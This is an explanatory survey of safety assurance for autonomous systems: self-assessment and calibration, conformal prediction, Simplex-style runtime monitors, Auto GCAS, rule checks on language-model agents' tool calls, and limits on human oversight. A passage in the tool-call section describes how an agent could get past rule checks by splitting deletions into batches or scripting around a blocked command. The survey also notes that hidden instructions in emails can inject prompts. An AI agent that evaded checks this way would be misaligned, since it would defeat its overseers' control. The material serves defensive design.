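Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether a robot's estimates of its own competence help operators. Participants in an online experiment guided a simulated robot across a grid, either steering it themselves or letting it drive. When the robot reported its expected outcome before the mission, participants' trust matched its ability more closely and they performed better, though their self-reported trust rose only slightly.

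The quality of the estimate matters. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* contrasts its results with an earlier experiment, in which showing people an image classifier's own probabilities did not increase their trust. In the newer experiments, learned scores that followed the machine's accuracy more closely raised trust by about 34% in one round and 52% in another. More trust is not always good, but people were also less likely to rely on the machine too much or too little, and the team performed better.

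An estimate made before a mission can become outdated when rock falls. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) therefore describes a robot that repeats the assessment during the mission, but only when it observes something unlikely according to its model. The robot calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. Suppose the drone's model gives a 70% chance of no fallen rocks in view, 22% of one, 6% of two and 2% of three. If the drone detects one rock, the index is 8%. If it detects two, the index is 2%, which is below the 5% threshold used in the experiments, so the drone simulates the rest of its mission again. Even if the model is accurate, the drone will detect two or three rocks in 8% of observations and run the simulation again each time, so some of the extra computation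 is wasted.

In the experiment, a simulated robot chose among three delivery points on a 50-by-50 grid with craters and dust. It made 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, the robot did equally well whether it assessed its competence only at the start or reassessed it during the run, and both methods beat a random choice of destination. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, reassessment produced significantly more deliveries than the initial assessment alone. The robot's confidence rose when obstacles disappeared and fell when they appeared.

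This was a favourable test because the robot's model matched the simulated world exactly, apart from the obstacle map. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) extended the work to live robots and studied how the threshold affects accuracy and the amount of computation. A higher threshold triggers more reassessments, which can catch changes sooner but take more computation.

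### Conformal prediction and abstention

Conformal prediction can add a guarantee to a system's confidence scores even if they are badly calibrated. Earlier, it gave a bound on the size of a network's error. It can also produce a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Suppose the drone has to recognise which of three tunnels leads home, and engineers want the set to include the right tunnel at least 90% of the time:

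1. They collect 99 junctions for which they know the right answer.
2. For each one, they record a score of 1 minus the probability that the drone's software gave to the right tunnel.
3. They take the 90th smallest score, say 0.85.
4. At a new junction, the set includes every tunnel whose score would be at most 0.85, so every tunnel with a probability of at least 15%.

If the software gives the three tunnels 80%, 12% and 8%, the set contains only the first, and the drone flies on. If it gives them 55%, 35% and 10%, the set contains two, and the drone asks for help. Ren, Dixit and colleagues used this rule for robots that plan with language models in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023).

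The general coverage statement for n known cases is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α,

if the cutoff is the score whose rank, counted from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the known cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. The proof needs no assumption about how good the software is. Poor software will simply produce larger sets and ask more often.

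The guarantee is an average over all junctions. If 90% of junctions are clear and 10% are dusty, the sets could contain the right tunnel 95% of the time in clear air and only 45% of the time in dust. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the drone is right 90% of the time when it acts alone. Out of 100 junctions, the set may miss the right tunnel at ten. If the drone acts alone at 50 junctions and these include all ten misses, it will be wrong at 20% of them.

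Selective abstention controls this second error rate. Engineers choose a confidence threshold, test the system on new tasks, and count failures only among tasks where its confidence is above the threshold. If the system completes 300 such tasks without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate when acting alone is below 1%, the limit in the drone example. They have to set the threshold before seeing these results, because otherwise they could pick one that happens to exclude every failure. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors but more requests for help.

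Both methods fail if new cases differ systematically from the known ones. Dust, a software update or an adversary can break exchangeability. A long task can also break it, because junctions on the same flight share a battery, sensors and dust. Engineers can reduce this problem by treating each flight as one case, but they then need many more flights.

### Language-model agents' predictions of their own success

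A language-model agent can state how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested such statements in three experiments. In the first, models predicted their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

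In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine tasks in a row, and the model could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model would break even if it accepted all of them. A well-calibrated model should accept a task if its chance of success is above 50%. Each model went through 512 such sequences and was told the result of every task it attempted.

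All the models remained overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half the offers and made a profit. Its ability to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones did not improve, but it could already do this to some extent and benefited once it began to decline the tasks it ranked as hardest. For example, a model that accepts half the offers and succeeds on 65% of them earns 15 cents per offer. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their own success, so their losses came mainly from errors in those estimates.

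The third experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix problems in real software. After each tool call, Barkan and colleagues asked the agent to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as agents learned more about the task. The Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved discrimination. It then rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, which made discrimination worse than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

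Agents can also misjudge finished work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that a Gemini agent, after completing its tasks, predicted a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best-calibrated estimates. Benchmark errors can exaggerate such gaps, because a test that rejects correct programs makes even a well-calibrated agent look overconfident.

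Training can reduce overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent stated its chance of finishing the task, and training scored this estimate against the final outcome using a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities. One such rule penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that states 30% has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that states 90% averages 0.57.

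Training cut the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at its tasks. From the first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Recognising hard tasks is enough to decide what to assign to an agent. For example, an owner could give someone else the METR tasks that GPT-5 always failed. On tasks the agent only sometimes completes, the owner also needs to know during an attempt whether to stop it, and here the evidence is weaker.

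### Model size and unfamiliar conditions

Larger models are not reliably better calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. But in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability rose, while GPT and Llama models showed no trend. That experiment ranked models by benchmark scores rather than by size, and its newest models date from late 2025. Better calibration may therefore depend more on how a company trains its models than on their size, which would also fit the gains in ALFWorld.

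Calibration often gets worse in unfamiliar conditions. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict which questions they could answer, and this ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the models' calibration got worse. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers and other networks on increasingly distorted inputs and found that calibration worsened as the distortion grew, whichever method produced the estimates. Good calibration in ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be well calibrated in a real office.

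### Estimates from a flawed model

The main weakness of self-assessment is that the estimate usually comes from the same model whose accuracy is in doubt. If the drone's model leaves out dust, its simulated flights will not crash in dust, and its expected-outcome score will be high even when dust puts the drone in danger. Suppose the simulations give a 0.1% chance of a crash, but there is a 5% chance that the model is seriously wrong, in which case the drone would crash half the time. The overall chance of a crash is then about 2.6%, which is above the 1% limit, so the drone should ask for help even though its own estimate is well below that limit.

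Checking the model's assumptions one by one is rarely practical. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a sophisticated system makes a huge number of them, that checking them all could take more computation than making the decision, and that designers cannot know in advance which ones will matter.

An independent estimator can help if its mistakes differ from those of the system it assesses. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, groups of separately trained networks generally performed best on distorted inputs. But five networks need five times the computation of one, and networks or language models with similar training data may still fail on the same inputs. Asking an agent to search for bugs also takes time, and the check described above came only after the agent had finished, too late to prevent an irreversible action.

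Updating the estimate during the task also takes time. In the earlier planning example, a new assessment that takes 0.4 seconds is worthwhile only if it raises the drone's chance of getting home by more than six percentage points on average. The assessment also has to start early enough, which requires an observation that contradicts the model. If dust makes the camera software report clear space where there is a wall, the observation matches the model's prediction and doesn't trigger a new assessment. A range sensor that works on a different principle might still detect the wall, and comparing its reading with a fixed minimum distance takes far less time than simulating the flight again.

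## Runtime monitors and backup controllers in trials and service

A check that compares one sensor reading with a minimum distance does not depend on how the drone's planner works. Engineers can therefore leave a complex controller unverified and instead verify a small safeguard that overrides its unsafe commands. The safeguard only has to keep the drone off the tunnel walls, not find a good route.

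This approach is attractive for systems that keep growing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safeguard gets no harder to verify when the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers do not have to verify the safeguard again when they change that controller. A team that updates its drone's planner every month could keep the same proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. If a drone's planner kept steering at the walls, the safeguard might prevent every crash, but the drone would never finish a scan.

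### The Simplex architecture step by step

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has three parts:

1. The main controller does the actual work. It may be a neural network or any other software that nobody can fully verify.
2. The backup controller is simple and verified. It may do nothing except brake.
3. The monitor checks each command from the main controller and decides which of the two has control.

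The monitor must act before the system breaks a safety rule. A car heading towards a wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Engineers define a smaller set of recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. At each check, the monitor predicts the state after one more decision period under the main controller. If that state is recoverable, the main controller keeps control. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while the current state is still recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the main controller does.

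Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s towards an obstacle and its brakes can slow it at 6 m/s². Braking takes 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the car covers another 3 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch to the backup controller when less than 21.75 metres remain. At 22 metres, it leaves the main controller in charge. At the next check, 19 metres remain, so the monitor switches to the backup controller, which brakes and stops the car 25 centimetres short of the obstacle.

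| Conditions | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of 0.2 s | 3.00 m | 18.75 m | 21.75 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 7.50 m | 18.75 m | 26.25 m |
| Delay of 0.2 s, main controller accelerates at 3 m/s² | 3.06 m | 20.28 m | 23.34 m |
| Delay of 0.2 s, wet road, brakes achieve 3 m/s² | 3.00 m | 37.50 m | 40.50 m |

A slower monitor, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, must intervene 4.5 metres earlier, so it will interrupt the main controller in more situations that would have turned out fine. If the sensors detect obstacles only 25 metres ahead, the faster monitor allows a top speed of 16.2 m/s and the slower one 14.6 m/s. A more thorough check is therefore worth the extra time only if it lets engineers reduce some other safety margin by more than the delay adds.

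The last row of the table shows how much the guarantee depends on the model. A monitor designed for dry roads would brake at 21.75 metres on the wet road, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 9.7 m/s. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) states that such a guarantee for spacecraft needs an accurate model of the motion, limits on disturbances and on the thrusters, and a verified set of safe end states. The paper also recommends that a spacecraft slow down or take another observation as its margin shrinks, while it can still recover.

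The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the danger has passed, the main controller may steer straight for the obstacle again, and control may switch back and forth many times a second, which can wear out brakes and motors. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the backup in control for a minimum time so that the system can settle. Other designs avoid abrupt switching by calculating the safe command closest to the one the main controller proposed, so a car going slightly too fast brakes gently.

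### Checking rules about time

Many requirements concern the order and timing of events rather than a single state. Runtime verification checks one run of a system against such a requirement. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and a tool turns it into a state machine. For the rule "whenever the link fails, the drone turns for home within two seconds", the machine waits until the link fails and then starts a timer. If the drone turns in time, the machine goes back to waiting; otherwise it reports a violation.

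The monitor cannot always give a final verdict on a rule during the run. If the rule is "never come within half a metre of a wall", the monitor can report a violation as soon as it happens, but it can confirm that the drone obeyed the rule only when the flight ends. If the rule is "eventually reach a marker", the monitor can confirm success as soon as the drone reaches the marker, but it can report failure only when the flight ends.

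Runtime verification avoids the state explosion that affects model checking because the monitor follows only the run that occurs, and its computation grows polynomially with the length of that run. But a monitor provides no evidence about situations that have not yet arisen, and it may detect a violation too late to prevent harm.

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a robot arm that grips the nozzle of a spent rocket motor and pulls it closer. They wrote 20 requirements and monitored eight of them, both in simulation and on a laboratory testbed. The simulated system met all eight, but on the testbed the monitors detected violations of two. One required a grip of 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach. The other required the arm to pull the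 target 0.3 to 0.5 metres, but a safety mode limited the arm to a shorter pull.

In both cases, the requirement was unrealistic for the hardware. The team changed the first to a range of 100 to 180 newtons, based on experiments, and lowered the minimum pull to 0.2 metres, based on similar real cases. Finding such errors is useful, but a team that relaxes a requirement because its system violated it needs separate evidence that the weaker requirement is strong enough.

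The researchers then injected a fault by reducing the grip to 40 newtons. The target slipped out, and the monitors for grip and pulling distance both flagged the problem, about 134 seconds after the system first registered a grasp. The monitors worked, but this test can't show what share of faults they would catch, because it used only one fault and the researchers had already written a rule against it. The monitors read log files after each run, so they could not have prevented the loss. Even a live monitor might have had little time to act, because the log recorded the loss right after the weak grip.

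Another requirement was that the target be motionless before contact. The team met this requirement by not moving the target, and wrote no monitor to check it. Real debris often tumbles, so a spacecraft would need some way to check whether its target is moving.

### Shields for learned policies

A shield is a safeguard for a policy learned by trial and error. At each step, it removes the actions that could lead to an unavoidable violation and lets the policy choose among the rest. Suppose a drone can change its speed by at most one cell per step, is moving at two cells per step, and has three free cells before a wall. If it speeds up to three, it will use all the free cells and hit the wall on the next step, when it must move at least two more, so the shield blocks this action. If it keeps its speed, it can move two cells, then one, and then stop. The shield allows it to keep its speed or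 slow down.

Engineers can also discourage unsafe actions by penalising them in training, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the right penalty is hard to choose and that penalties do not guarantee safety in operation. A shield can guarantee safety during and after training if its model of the environment is correct. But a policy trained behind a shield may never experience the consequences of a bad action and so may not learn to avoid it, which means that removing the shield later may be unsafe. Researchers have not yet settled how best to include a shield in training.

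### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on its F-16s in 2014, so the system has a service record of more than ten years. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns or lose track of where the ground is. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

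Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the main controller is usually a human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. It takes over if this path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain on a stored map, and returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

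The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, for example. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so. False alarms are hard to avoid when real emergencies are rare. If pilots needed help on one flight in 100,000 and the system intervened needlessly on one in 10,000, there would be ten false alarms for every real one.

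In 1995, researchers asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would feel too early. Based on the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should act only in the last 1.5 seconds in which it could still save the aircraft.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier count by the laboratory was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These figures probably come from different dates.

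This is strong evidence that a backup controller can save lives in service, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system works. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from such crashes, but these counts leave out crashes it failed to prevent, false activations and hours flown. Even 11 saves with no failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system prevents more than about 76% of such crashes.

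Conditions also favour this safeguard because terrain does not move, engineers understand the aircraft's motion very well, and a climb is nearly always an escape. A monitor for a car in a busy street can also rely on a good model of the vehicle, but the traffic and pedestrians around it move, and no single manoeuvre is so reliably safe.

### Rule checks on agents' tool calls

Engineers have applied the same idea to language-model agents, whose tool calls are structured requests to, say, delete a file or send an email. A small program outside the model checks each call before it runs. The program can allow the call, block it, replace it with a harmless one or ask a person. Its rules can refer to earlier calls, as in runtime verification. For example, once an agent has read a confidential file, the program could block every email to an address outside the company. This rule holds without anyone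 verifying the language model, as long as the agent cannot bypass the program or send data by another route.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports that such rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by programming agents and all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, with delays of only milliseconds. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the household rules instead, they caught about 71% of the hazards. The results depend heavily on who writes the rules, and they cover only hazards that the benchmark's designers had anticipated.

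Safeguards can also prevent useful work. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents a system that defends against attackers who hide instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads. The system tracks where each piece of data came from and uses this to decide which tool calls to allow. It completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks with a security guarantee, while an undefended agent completed 84%. That loss is small enough for many businesses to accept, but the guarantee covers only the policies that someone has written down.

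Complete rules are much harder to write for an office agent than for an aircraft. No short rule covers every way to harm a company as "do not hit the ground" covers every collision with terrain. If a rule requires approval to delete more than ten records at once, an agent can delete nine records a hundred times. If a rule blocks the delete command, the agent can write a script that does the same thing. Engineers can instead allow only a short list of approved actions. This closes most of the gaps, but it removes much of the flexibility that people use such agents for, and even approved actions can do harm in combination.

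### Systems without a safe state

When a machine cannot stop, as a car usually can, engineers look for a pattern it can repeat safely, such as a circle at a safe height for an aircraft or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. Fuel limits how long either can last. The mine drone has worse options because it cannot hover for long or land safely just anywhere.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by including the battery charge in the recoverable set, so that the drone turns back while it can still get home. They would also have to account for rock that may have fallen behind the drone. Stopping is often safe for a software agent, but not halfway through moving a database, when some records exist in neither the old system nor the new one.

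A monitor also cannot determine the right response on its own. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect this, and the car could then brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Someone has to choose among these options in advance and verify the choice.

### The cost of computing recoverable states

The car in the braking example has only two variables, distance and speed, so the recoverable set follows from a short formula. For more complex systems, engineers may have to calculate it numerically. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables, but 10^24 for the 12 variables of a simulated drone. Methods that avoid such a grid often find only a small part of the recoverable set, so the monitor intervenes too often.

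Engineers usually avoid calculating the whole set. Like Auto GCAS, a monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state and check that it ends in a small set known to be safe. This takes far less computation, but the prediction becomes less accurate the longer the manoeuvre takes. If engineers allow for wind and other disturbances, the monitor has to check a range of possible paths, and it increasingly overestimates that range, as happens in the verification of neural controllers.

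The check may also take too long. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes monitors that verify a proposed sequence of commands during operation and return to a stored safe plan if time runs out. A late check is harmless as long as the stored plan is still safe. This works well in a fixed environment, but a falling rock could block the stored route.

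### Faults that reach the safeguard

If the monitor uses the same camera as the main controller, dust can give both bad data. A separate sensor and checks for missing or implausible readings both help. Zheng and colleagues recommend that learned perception software output "unknown" when it is operating outside its expected conditions, instead of a guess that the monitor would treat as correct. The monitor still needs a safe response to "unknown". Auto GCAS does not activate when a subsystem it depends on has failed. This prevents it from steering a healthy aircraft into the ground because of bad data, but leaves the pilot without its protection.

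The safeguard's own software can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor or backup controller, nothing keeps the machine safe. Engineers can run the safeguard on a separate computer or on a verified kernel such as seL4. Both add cost, and every added component can fail or give attackers another way in. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against a safeguard if a simple controller that engineers can verify directly would be enough.

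### Conflicts between safeguards

Safeguards that each work correctly can still cause an accident together. Suppose two cars drive at 15 m/s, one behind the other, and the rear car's monitor has a delay of 0.2 seconds. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², a gap of 3 metres is enough. If the front car's backup controller brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the front car stops in 14.1 metres while the rear car still needs 21.8 metres, so the gap must be at least 7.7 metres. At a gap of 5 metres, the front car's emergency stop would cause a collision.

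Conflicts can also occur within one machine. An aircraft may have one safeguard against hitting the ground, another against hitting other aircraft and a third against entering forbidden airspace. Some designs deal with the most urgent danger first. They are simple to build but may send the aircraft into forbidden airspace to avoid a hill. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids every danger. The US Air Force is developing one that covers ground and air collisions, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that combining safeguards in this way adds a great deal of cost and time.

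For systems with many parts, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines safeguards with the assume-guarantee method. Each component's safeguard enforces the guarantees that the other components rely on. In the two-car example, the front car might guarantee never to brake harder than 6 m/s², or the rear car might always allow for braking at 8 m/s². The first could prevent the front car from stopping for a child, and the second would require longer following distances. Either would prevent the collision if all vehicles followed it, but cars from different manufacturers and cars with human drivers have no such agreement.

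## Studies of people supervising autonomous systems

When a safeguard cannot settle a case, it often passes the decision to a person. A rule check may hold an agent's request until someone approves it, and a car may signal its driver to take over when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions. The person then has to understand the situation and act before the deadline. This gets harder as systems become faster and each person supervises more of them.

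### Driver takeover times

Researchers have studied such handovers in self-driving cars that may need the driver's help at short notice. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, gives figures that appear to come from this meta-analysis. Across 520 cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. An operator who took the mean time to react would miss the mine drone's two-second deadline.

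Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else that required their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. Since urgency shortens takeover times, some of the longest averages probably come from drivers who saw no need to hurry.

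The meta-analysis also found that the spread of takeover times grows with the mean, so distraction produces many more very slow responses. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and their standard deviation is half the mean. With a mean of 2.7 seconds, about 6% of drivers take longer than five seconds. If distraction raises the mean to 4 seconds, about 24% do. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) makes a similar point about averages and adds that the meta-analysis measured how fast drivers took over, not how well.

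A driver with both hands on the wheel may not yet be safe. In an experiment in *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with no other task gripped the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but needed about 4.2 seconds to reach a safe position. Drivers who had been reading the news needed about 5 seconds.

Much of this research uses driving simulators (*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, 2026). Simulators let researchers repeat an emergency safely, but participants know something is likely to happen within the hour, while a real driver may have gone months without a takeover. Experiments also often assign a single distracting task, although people in real cars switch between several. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, 2025) tested 32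 people in a simulator and found that varied tasks and frequent switching significantly affected how they took over.

### Automation bias

A supervisor with plenty of time may still fail to check. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking at other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, with or without an aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with about 3% of the same events for students without it. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong recommendations, even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

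This makes a human check much less valuable than it appears. Suppose an aid misses 5% of problems and a person working alone misses 3%. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss 0.15%. But if the person misses 41% of the problems that the aid misses, the pair will miss about 2%, only slightly better than the person alone. The rates would differ for trained pilots or programmers, but the same calculation applies to anyone who reviews the output of a system that is usually right.

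Making people responsible for the result may improve their supervision. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Reliance on AI may also weaken the skills that checking requires. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), described in the same paper, developers learning a new programming library understood it less well when they used AI, and were worse at reading and debugging code, without being significantly faster on average. These developers were learning something new, so the experiments are weaker evidence about experts who already know the code.

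### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed a simple estimate of this number in the early 2000s. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it ready to work alone again. The estimate, called fan-out, is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

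If each drone can work alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can help four others before the first needs attention again, so one operator can supervise five drones.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drone | 240 s | 60 s | 5 |
| Operator needs 20 s to recall what each drone was doing | 240 s | 80 s | 4 |
| Drone works three times as fast | 80 s | 60 s | 2.3 |
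| Both changes | 80 s | 80 s | 2 |

A faster drone reaches its next problem sooner, but the operator takes just as long to deal with it. Engineers can raise the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, by making each drone more competent, so that it needs help less often, or by giving the operator a display that makes each problem quicker to understand.

The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that the drones need help one after another. If two need help at once, one has to wait, and a drone without a safe state may not be able to. The formula also leaves out fatigue and mistakes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, borrow the term "span of control" from management research for the number of AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They argue that finding this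 number is crucial, and expect it to depend on the task and on how important reliability is.

### A queue of requests

Suppose twenty software agents each raise six requests an hour, for a total of 120. A reviewer who needs a minute for each can clear only 60, so the backlog grows by 60 an hour. After two hours, a new request has 120 others ahead of it and waits two hours. If it needs a decision within ten minutes, even a careful review will come too late.

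Ten agents would match the reviewer's capacity exactly, but only if their requests arrived at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait is about 30 seconds with five agents and four and a half minutes with nine. With ten, the queue tends to keep growing, because the reviewer cannot work ahead when there are no requests waiting.

The company can hire a second reviewer or slow the agents down. Otherwise it has to give each request less attention or leave some unreviewed.

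| Method | Requests reviewed per hour | Time for each | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of ten similar requests | 120 | 24 s | Speed and individual attention |
| Random sample of half | 60 | 60 s | Any check on the other half |
| Riskiest quarter only | 30 | 120 s | Protection from risks that the filter misses |

Batching saves time because the reviewer learns the context only once. But the first request in each batch waits about four and a half minutes for the other nine, and one harmful request is easy to overlook among nine ordinary ones.

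Random sampling gives a fair estimate of how often agents make mistakes but is a poor way to prevent them. A reviewer who recognises 80% of harmful requests but sees only a random half of all requests will stop about 40% of the harmful ones.

Risk-based escalation can stop more harmful requests than random sampling. If a filter sends 90% of the harmful requests to the same reviewer, the reviewer stops 72% of the total. If it sends only half, the reviewer stops 40%, the same as with random sampling. The filter's reliability is especially doubtful if it depends on the agents' own confidence, since many agents are overconfident. Reviewing a small random sample of the requests that the filter does not escalate would help the company find out what the filter misses.

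Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, models what happens as agents keep getting faster. In simplified form, agents make *r* changes an hour, a share *f* of them is faulty, and people can read *c* changes an hour. A reader notices a fault with probability *d*. The number of faulty changes that escape each hour is

r × f × (1 − ρd), where ρ = min(1, c/r).

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, and readers can check 60 changes an hour and notice 80% of the faults in them. If agents produce 60 changes an hour, 0.6 faults escape each hour, rising to 3.6 at 120 changes and 9.6 at 240. Doubling output from 60 to 120 multiplies escaped faults by six. Gholinejad presents this as a model, not a measurement, and assumes that faster agents make mistakes just as often. If better agents cut the share of faulty changes to a sixth, only 0.6 faults an hour would escape at 120 changes,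 the same as at 60 with the original agents.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Some of the most detailed workplace evidence so far comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

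By April 2026, the average active developer made 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase, because developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it. After accounting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated the gain associated with AI at 1.46 times.

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

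| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |

If these percentages cover the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This fits Gholinejad's assumption that people can review only a fixed amount of work carefully. But a reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it, because good code may need no comment. Some of the fall in human review was deliberate, because the company began letting AI reviewers approve some changes automatically.

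The quality measures did not get worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against slower harm. The measures miss serious incidents, undiscovered security holes, and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also warn that developers may have used AI for safer changes. The company had an unlimited budget for AI tools and many new code repositories, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. A bank or a hospital might not allow automated approval.

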